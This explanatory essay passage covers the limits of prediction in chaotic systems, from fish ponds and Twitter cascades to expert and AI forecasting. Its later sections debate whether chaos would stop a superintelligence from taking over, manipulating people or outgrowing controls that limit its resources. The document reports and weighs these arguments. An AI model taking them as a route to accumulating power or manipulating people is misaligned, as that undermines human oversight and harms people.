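Outside the laboratory, the horizon depends heavily on what people forecast. Petchey and colleagues cite influenza forecasts that predicted the timing of an outbreak's peak up to seven weeks ahead, even though the spread of infectious disease can be chaotic. Freya Olsson and colleagues reported in 2025 on more than 100,000 forecasts of water temperature and oxygen in seven American lakes, for 1 to 30 days ahead. Only 10 of the 29 temperature models and 6 of the 15 oxygen models beat the baseline. Since those models had some skill in the same lakes, an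 intrinsic limit can't explain why the others failed.

### Why a short record rarely proves chaos

For decades, surveys of wild populations found hardly any chaos. One large survey found it in only 1 of 634 records. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) studied 172 records of birds, mammals, fish, insects and plankton, each with 30 to 197 counts. Their most reliable method classified 34 per cent of the records as chaotic, and two others gave 41 and 51 per cent.

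Most earlier surveys had fitted models in which a population's next count depends only on its present one. Suppose that 1,000 hares become 1,400 in a year with few foxes and 900 in a year with many. A model that uses only the present hare count treats the difference as random noise, so it can't detect chaos that arises from the two species' effects on each other. When Rogers and colleagues restricted their method to a single past count, the share of records classified as chaotic fell from 34 to 10 per cent. With the standard population equations that earlier surveys had used, it fell to 6 per cent or less.

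Noise can also make a population look chaotic when it isn't. The simplest way to look for chaos is to find two moments in the record when the population was in nearly the same state and measure how fast it diverged afterwards. But a cold spring or a counting mistake also makes similar moments diverge. Rogers and colleagues tried six methods on simulated populations, where they knew which ones were chaotic. These are the results for three of them:

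| Method | Chaotic records missed | Other records wrongly called chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing similar moments directly | 8% | 66% |
| Measuring error growth in a fitted model | 29% | 4% |
| A "decision tree" of several tests | 73% | 2% |

By Bayes' rule, a finding of chaos from the direct comparison multiplies the odds that a population is chaotic by only 1.4 (0.92/0.66), which would raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to 58 per cent. The same finding from the fitted model multiplies the odds by about 18, which would raise it to 95 per cent, provided that the real population resembles the simulated ones. Benincà and colleagues used both approaches for this reason.

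Tests on short records miss chaos more often than they falsely detect it. When Rogers and colleagues cut the chaotic records to 30 counts, 42 per cent were no longer classified as chaotic. Among records with at least 70 counts, 58 per cent were chaotic. Plankton account for some of that increase, but in a group of long records without plankton, 40 per cent were still chaotic.

Counting too rarely has a similar effect. If a biologist counted the chaotic fish pond only once every 20 weeks, an error of one part in a million would grow between counts to the size of the population's whole range, and the numbers would look random. A short record also describes only the period it covers, and a population may behave regularly for 30 years and chaotically afterwards.

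Chaos was most common in small organisms that reproduce quickly. Rogers and colleagues found it in 81 per cent of records for plant plankton, 43 per cent for insects, 18 per cent for birds and 16 per cent for mammals. Among chaotic populations, the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small errors grow, was roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass. Errors would therefore grow about a tenth as fast in a species a million times heavier, and forecasts of equal quality would reach about ten times further ahead.

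The figure of a third gives a few places heavy weight, since 33 of the 34 plankton records came from a single location. If each location is counted once, and called chaotic when most of its records clearly are, 12 of 57 locations were chaotic, or 21 per cent. That is still far more than 1 in 634, and it suggests that many wild populations have an intrinsic limit on how far ahead they can be predicted. In most cases, nobody has measured how close present forecasts come to that limit.

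### Which posts will spread?

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would share a post on Twitter, using only information from before it appeared. They used 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015, all linking to popular websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks of posts and used them to make predictions for the last week.

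Information about the content alone, such as its subject and how often people had shared the same link before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding how widely people had shared the author's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for posts with the fullest information. Everything else together added almost nothing. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is intrinsic randomness, but it could also come from things they didn't measure, such as which followers were online.

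They then simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million people. Anyone who received a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of starting person and infectiousness, so results within each set of runs could differ only by chance. If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew everything at the start could reach an R² of about 0.93. If infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent from post to post, the highest R² she could reach was 0.60, even though she knew exactly how infectious each post was.

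Martin and colleagues think this is because more infectious posts reach more people, but their reach also varies more. In the simplest model of spreading, each person passes a post to R others on average. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the average number of people reached by a third, but increases the variance nearly fivefold. A forecaster does even worse if she can only estimate how infectious a post is. In one set of simulations, increasing the error in her estimate from 20 to 30 per cent cut the share of variance her forecasts explained (R²) from 0.8 to below 0.6.

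These ceilings are intrinsic limits of the simulation, where the researchers made every decision to share a matter of chance. A real person may ignore a post because her train has just arrived, and a forecaster who knew about the train could predict that. So we can't learn from the simulation how much of the variation on Twitter is truly random.

Predictions can score low even when a system has no randomness once it has started. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, used a type of model in which each agent switches from one choice to another once enough of its neighbours have switched. Anyone who knew the whole network, every agent's threshold and which agents switched first could calculate exactly how many would follow. Ormerod and Evans instead predicted the number from a few summary measures, which explained 32 to 46 per cent of the variance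 on average, depending on the type of network. These scores are close to those on Twitter, but here all the unexplained variance was due to information that the summaries left out.

Forecasts improve greatly once a post has begun to spread, as they did with the shoppers who copied one another. Martin and colleagues call waiting to see this early spread "peeking". Peeking can help an advertiser decide where to spend the rest of a budget, but it doesn't help anyone write a popular post.

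### 160 teams and a child's grades

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict people's lives using a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

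The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a simple model with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status, all at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

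The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them hardly helped. Every team had trouble predicting the same children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. A better choice of method therefore probably wouldn't have improved the predictions much with these data. But all the teams had the same family records, so the contest couldn't show how well they would have predicted with other data.

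Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the error into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose data are identical. Learning error is the average squared gap between the prediction for such a group and the group's true average. Collecting more information about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but it also makes the averages harder to learn. Even if each of the 12,942 items were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. One way to separate the two errors is to add families while keeping the questions the same, because any improvement would then come from a smaller learning error.

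Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes of irreducible error. They selected many children whose grades the best model had badly mispredicted, and they didn't tell the main interviewers the predicted or actual grades. Charles's predicted average was 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He was at an online school, and that term he had studied in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

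This happened years after the last data the model had received, so no question at age nine could have recorded it. In other cases, a survey question could have recorded the missing information. Lola's average was 3.75, much higher than the predicted 3.04. When she was young and her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, but the survey had no record of this. Hennessey's average was 1.25, when the model had predicted 2.71. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described fights, being thrown out of the house and crying at school.

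These stories make the errors understandable, but they don't show that better questions would have prevented them. People can usually find a reason for an outcome they already know about, and other children with a kind neighbour may have done badly. The interviews didn't reveal any small set of missing questions that would have improved the predictions for most children. They also can't show how much of the total error came from later events and how much from poor measurement.

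Calling such an error "irreducible" can mislead because, as Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, it is irreducible only for someone with a particular set of information. A forecaster who visited Charles in the middle of that term would have expected lower grades. Yan and Rahal also say that nobody can establish whether an outcome in an open, changing system is predictable in an absolute sense. The challenge is therefore safer to read as evidence about how far six years of a child's life can be predicted from a very good survey.

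How accurately lifespans can be predicted depends heavily on the data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several machine learning methods predicted individual lifespans from basic social and demographic facts with an R² of only 0.013. Most of its predictions were between 76 and 82 years. A doctor who had just found an advanced cancer could predict that patient's lifespan far better, so this score is well below any intrinsic limit.

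### Experts over 25 years

In forecasts of world politics, the agents are governments and their rivals. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 experts in the 1980s. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the experts did best on questions about the following year, and that their accuracy fell towards that of random guessing at three to five years. In later tournaments, the most accurate volunteers, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, predicted better 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers did 100 days ahead. Both groups could read the same news, so an intrinsic limit on prediction doesn't explain the ordinary volunteers' shorter horizon.

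Forecasts may reach further for things that change slowly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions included which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts looked further ahead, on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

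The comparison with generalists is important because forecasts of rare changes are easy to get right. If a border has a 1 per cent chance of changing each year, someone who always predicts no change over 25 years will be right 78 per cent of the time, without knowing anything about the countries. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons shows that knowledge of the subject was useful. They had no advantage on borders, which could mean that border changes have a short intrinsic horizon or that the specialists shared a mistaken theory. It is hard to tell which, because a single event can decide many forecasts at once. The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 created 15 independent countries but tested forecasters' understanding only once.

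Few other long-range forecasts are clear enough to score. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy explains that he could learn little from the record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and hardly any stated a probability. Open Philanthropy notes that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check, for instance when a government agency stops collecting the figures.

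At short range, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a comparison of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. The two groups may be similarly accurate because both have used most of the relevant public information. They may also share the same mistakes, since the programs learned from what people wrote. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody knows how the programs' accuracy will decline on less conventional questions. No AI forecaster has existed long enough to have a 25-year record.

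### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress have recently been reliable for much less than two years ahead. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

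Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasts about the whole economy were more accurate. Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now.

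Todd blames his errors mainly on his model. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On the curve AI progress was following, a score takes no longer to go from 10 to 20 per cent than from 2 to 4. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

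This suggests that much of the error was avoidable, but the evidence is weaker than the number of missed forecasts implies, because nearly all of them depended on whether the faster trend would continue. A forecaster who simply assumed it would has in effect been right only once, and may be wrong next time if progress slows.

The timing of the scoring also favours the conclusion that people expected too little. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already be judged too low if AI had passed it, but a forecast that was too high couldn't fail until the end of the year. Todd's prediction that leading AI companies would have revenue of 225 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The timing can't explain a gap as big as the one between 32 and 94 per cent, but the proportion of forecasts that were too low may fall when the remaining questions close.

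*AI 2027*, a prominent forecast published in 2025 as a detailed scenario, describes AI overtaking people at nearly everything within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, a development the scenario expected in 18 months would take 24. But the scenario underestimated earnings. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around 65 billion.

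## What can an agent achieve beyond its forecast horizon?

An agent that can steer a system toward an outcome often needs much less foresight than one that can only watch and predict where the system will go. A cyclist can't predict which way her handlebars will point a minute from now, but she can be fairly sure that she will still be upright, because she notices each wobble and corrects it before it grows.

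The reason is *feedback*, the practice of observing a system, correcting it and observing it again. Suppose a small deviation from the intended course grows by a factor g at every step, and the agent can measure the state to within an error ε. If it makes a correction every k steps, the largest deviation it has to deal with is about

ε × gᵏ

An agent can't correct an error too small for it to measure, so an error of about ε survives each correction and grows until the next one. The formula doesn't include the total length of the journey, so an agent that corrects its course every week needs a forecast that is good for one week, even if it wants to stay on course for ten years.

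### Holding a chaotic pond steady

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to steer a chaotic system with very small corrections. Such a system typically has infinitely many cycles, and it would repeat any one of them forever if it were exactly on it. The cycles are unstable, so the slightest deviation grows and the system soon leaves, but it keeps coming back near them. The controller chooses a useful cycle, waits until the system comes close to it, and then slightly adjusts a setting to move the system back towards the cycle.

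In the fish pond, the simplest cycle is a density that stays the same. The pond's rule is x → rx(1 − x), where the growth parameter r is 4. A density of 0.75 leads to 4 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is 0.75 again. Close to this point, a deviation doubles and changes sign each week, because the rule multiplies it by r(1 − 2x), or −2. A density of 0.753 leads to 0.744 and then to 0.762.

Now suppose a biologist can change r a little each week by giving the fish more or less food. A change of Δr shifts the next density by x(1 − x) × Δr, or about 0.19 × Δr. If the present deviation is d, next week's is therefore about

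−2d + 0.1875 × Δr

This is zero when Δr is 10.7 times d. If the density is 0.753, she should raise r from 4 to 4.032, which will make next week's density 0.7499. Changing r by less than 1 per cent makes the deviation about 36 times smaller instead of letting it double. In *The control of chaos*, Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) derive the same rule for longer cycles, such as the one in which the pond alternates between 0.345 and 0.905. She can switch to that cycle by leaving the pond alone until it comes near one of those densities.

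Suppose she can measure the density to within 0.001. If she only watches, the error in her forecast reaches 0.1 in about seven weeks. If she adjusts r every week, the density stays within about 0.002 of 0.75, so she can correctly forecast next year's density. When she stops, the density can drift 0.1 away from 0.75 in about six weeks. If she waited five weeks between corrections, the deviation could reach about 0.03, and she would then need larger changes in r and a more exact formula for choosing them.

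She may have to wait a long time before she can start. If she can't change r by more than 0.032, the density must first come within 0.003 of 0.75 by itself, which takes more than 400 weeks on average. If she can change r ten times as much, the average wait is about 40 weeks.

Small pushes along the way can shorten the wait, as Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed for systems much like the pond. A change of one millionth in the density typically grows to about 0.1 in 17 weeks, so a push that small today can determine the density four months later. But choosing the right single push requires as long a forecast as ordinary prediction does, so she would have to know today's density to much better than a millionth. Otherwise, she would have to make corrections as she goes.

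Random shocks also limit the method. Ott and colleagues found that if large shocks are rare, the system stays near its cycle most of the time but occasionally escapes, and the controller has to wait again. If large shocks are frequent, the method doesn't work. Slow action is another problem. When measuring and adjusting take longer than a cycle, the controller can calculate the correction one or more cycles ahead, as in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994). In the pond, each extra week of delay would double the effect of a measurement error.

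The controller can find the cycles and the size of the corrections from a record of the system's past behaviour, without knowing its equations. Researchers have used this and related methods on lasers, electronic circuits, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. But when Boccaletti and colleagues reviewed the field in 2000, controlling patterns that extend over a large space was still an open problem. A wheat exchange would be harder still to control. With hundreds of traders, the market may rarely return close to a chosen state, and no one person controls a setting that affects them all.

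### When somebody pushes back

The traders would also resist being steered if it cost them money. *Two-Player Yorke's Game of Survival in Chaotic Transients* (Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2025) studies a contest of this kind. It uses the pond's rule with r = 4.5, which gives a result above 1 for any density between one third and two thirds, so almost every starting density eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1. Player A tries to push the density out of this range, and player B tries to keep it inside forever. At each step the rule acts first, and then each player can raise or lower the result by up to a fixed amount.

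B can survive by keeping the density near 0.778, where it would remain constant if nobody pushed. Near this value, each step multiplies a deviation by −2.5. Suppose A can push by up to 0.015 and B by up to 0.040, and they move at the same time. If B always aims for 0.778, A's push can leave the density up to 0.015 away. By the next step, this deviation grows to at most 0.039, which B can still cancel. B therefore survives indefinitely without predicting what A will do.

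If A could push by 0.016 and B by only 0.038, the deviation could grow to 0.041 and this strategy would fail. B could still hold the density near 0.778 if it saw A's push before choosing its own. Alfaro and colleagues worked out who can guarantee a win for many combinations of push limits. For a large share of these combinations, seeing the opponent's move first made no difference. For others, when both players moved at once, neither could guarantee a win from certain starting densities, so the outcome depended on the moves they chose.

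Both players know the rule and the exact density, which real rivals rarely do, but the game still shows why a sensitive system doesn't automatically give a clever agent an advantage. Another agent who notices a small push in time can often reverse its effect with a small push of their own. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (2014) notes that, near a tipping point, a relatively small change can dramatically alter the course of a system the controller has measured and understood well. A rival with equally good measurements could use that sensitivity too.

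### Plans that can change

Most agents can keep adjusting their own plans, even though they can't control the systems around them. Suppose a bakery's demand for flour changes each month by a random amount, typically 10 sacks up or down. If the baker orders a year's flour in advance at today's rate, her typical error over the year will be about 25 sacks a month. If she instead orders each month at the previous month's rate, her typical error will be 10 sacks, less than half as large, and she won't need to forecast anything a year ahead.

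Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, analysed a decision-maker who continually receives new forecasts and can change course at a cost. They found that short-range forecasts can be more valuable than long-range ones, even when changing course is expensive. This depends on the agent being able to change course. The American Economic Association's summary of their work gives the contrasting example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it two months later if the weather is bad. Similarly, a mill that needs three years to build a silo has to forecast its storage needs three years ahead, however often it checks the market.

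An agent can also give up some profit to keep its options open. Suppose a mill can buy a wheat-only machine that will earn 100 a year if wheat stays cheap and 20 if it doesn't. Another machine grinds wheat or rye and earns 85 a year in either case. If p is the probability that wheat stays cheap, the first machine earns 20 + 80p on average, which is more than 85 only if p is above about 81 per cent. A manager who can't predict cheap wheat with that much confidence should buy the flexible machine.

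Sometimes the best plan is to avoid whatever is hard to predict, as professional pinball players do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, since plans are easier to make in a predictable world. It compares this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones.

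Speed can also replace foresight. A robot from Japan's Ishikawa laboratory wins at rock-paper-scissors even against a random player, whose next move nobody can forecast. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the player's hand is forming, then makes the winning shape too quickly for the player to notice the delay. A commenter describes this robot in a LessWrong discussion of Heninger's essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* and argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Some systems can even be controlled without feedback. A rigid pendulum will stay balanced above its pivot if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough.

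### Estimating one's own horizon

An agent that keeps revising its plans still has to decide how far ahead to plan. In 2008, Van Dyke Parunak and colleagues built a simulation in which each agent planned using "ghosts", simple copies of itself that explored many possible futures at once and interacted through a shared environment. Looking further ahead made the predictions more useful up to a point, beyond which they became misleading. An agent could estimate this point from local information and adjust how far ahead it looked.

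The biologist could do something similar with an ensemble of 50 simulated ponds. If her counts are accurate to 0.001, then after about nine weeks the simulated densities will be spread as widely as those in the long-run record, and she should stop using them.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. A trader who simulates the wheat exchange will overestimate her horizon if none of her simulations includes a rival's secret plan to sell on Friday. So an agent should also compare such estimates with how its past forecasts turned out.

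### Would chaos hold back a very capable AI?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a chaotic system for long. They define this hypothetical superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. It might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but the long-run statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, so even a statistical forecast can fail.

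In AI Impacts' example, an AI says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson, who are also that page's main authors, call such a plan ridiculous because the chain would at some point pass through something chaotic. They are probably right about a plan that depends on every link and allows no corrections, since even a small chance of error at each link would compound along the chain.

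Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead, because the best possible forecast gets closer to the forecast from a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be much better than people at engineering, but to have a smaller advantage, if any, at running a company for the long term. They think the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems with short-term goals. For example, a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers might compete well with a company run entirely by AI. They stress that they haven't proved these claims.

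Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from the Swedish army's tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Chief executives of the largest companies scored 0.85 and mayors 0.6, although Barak and Edelman think these jobs involve longer-term decisions. This is weak evidence about AI, because the gap between lawyers and the top executives is tiny and the tests don't cover abilities far above the human range. AI Impacts adds that companies may accept a lower score in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma.

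Their general point about forecasting has better support, since the experts in Tetlock's research also did little better than guessing when they forecast a few years ahead. But the superforecasters could predict further ahead, which suggests that skill can matter well beyond the shortest range. Nobody has measured how quickly an AI's advantage would shrink as it forecasts further into the future, and the rate probably varies by subject.

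Critics of these arguments reply that power doesn't depend on long forecasts. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* imagines an agent with two choices, one that leads into complete chaos and one that gives it everything it wants. The agent only needs to learn to take the second, so it doesn't matter that it can't predict the first. The same commenter lists ways to get a high pinball score without predicting the ball, such as opening the machine or moving the ball with magnets. Another points out that an AI would have to outperform people, not overcome the physical limits on prediction. A pinball player who was no better than the best human, but never got tired or distracted, would win nearly every competition.

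A small advantage can also add up over time, even if the agent can't predict far ahead. An agent with a 52 per cent chance of winning each round of a contest has about a 62 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, 89 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. An AI that traded, negotiated or wrote software slightly better than its competitors could gain a great deal over the years. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, that no single loss is ruinous and that opponents don't learn from their defeats. Opponents in a market often do learn, and one large loss can bankrupt a trader who is usually right.

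*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos kept an AI close to human level, it should also have kept people from gaining their enormous power over other animals. To show that an AI couldn't go much further than people have, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding, and nobody has done that. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show how many useful patterns remain.

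Resources can matter more than skill. In the pinball discussion, a defender of the argument says that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. On this view, people could control AI systems by limiting their information and equipment. Another commenter replies that many people are giving AI systems as many resources as they can.

It is well established that no intelligence can forecast a chaotic system far ahead from an imperfect measurement, and that feedback can stabilize some chaotic systems. But both sides are guessing how large an advantage AI would have in politics, business or war. AI Impacts concedes that it is hard to prove when large, complicated systems are chaotic, and that people can engineer the chaos out of some of them. It also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people helped by narrow AI could compete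 with a superintelligence. The plans that chaos doesn't rule out may still be harmful.

### Does chaos in neurons reach behaviour?

Heninger and Johnson also argue that a superintelligence would find people hard to manipulate if it couldn't predict how their brains would respond. Their argument depends on how much chaos there is in the brain and whether it affects what people do.

The evidence for chaos is strongest in single neurons and small groups of them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which single nerve cells from sea slugs and lobsters fired chaotically. Nerve cells in one part of a guinea pig's brain acted as linked oscillators, and their chaos made a forecaster lose one bit of information every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In another experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded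 to every flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeated every two flashes, above 12 it repeated every four, and above 15 it was chaotic.

Brains can also switch chaos off. The part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells normally fires chaotically, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. Each familiar smell seems to have its own rhythm, much like the unstable cycles that Ott and colleagues used in their method. They had speculated that the brain might need chaos to regulate complex living things, because chaos lets small signals switch a system between many kinds of behaviour.

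The evidence that the whole brain is chaotic is mixed. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when a forecaster loses one bit every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measuring the brain a million times more precisely would then extend her forecast by only 6 to 10 seconds. But scientists disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks had stable states that predicted what they were doing, with bursts of rapid, chaotic changes when their behaviour changed. A forecaster might therefore be good at predicting what someone does while they continue an activity, but bad at predicting when they will stop.

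Some erratic behaviour may come directly from erratic neurons. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* describes a moth that turns away from a bat's ultrasound, then tumbles unpredictably as the bat gets closer and the neurons controlling its flight fire more and more irregularly. But irregular firing could also come from noise, and an animal dodging a predator is a special case.

AI Impacts concludes that completely predicting or controlling a human brain is impossible. It argues that chaos could magnify atomic-scale uncertainty until it changed a person's behaviour, and that correcting for this would require precise adjustments inside the brain more than once a second. But the effect would have to pass through every level from atoms to neurons to decisions, and averaging at any level could stop it. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody has shown whether the effect passes through all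 of them.

A manipulator may not need to predict anyone's brain in detail. A salesman can watch a customer's face and change his approach after every sentence. If one person in a thousand usually answers a fraudster's message, he can send it to a million people and expect about a thousand replies without knowing who will answer. AI Impacts suspects there is a fairly low limit on how persuasive anything can be, but says it hasn't yet checked this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed.
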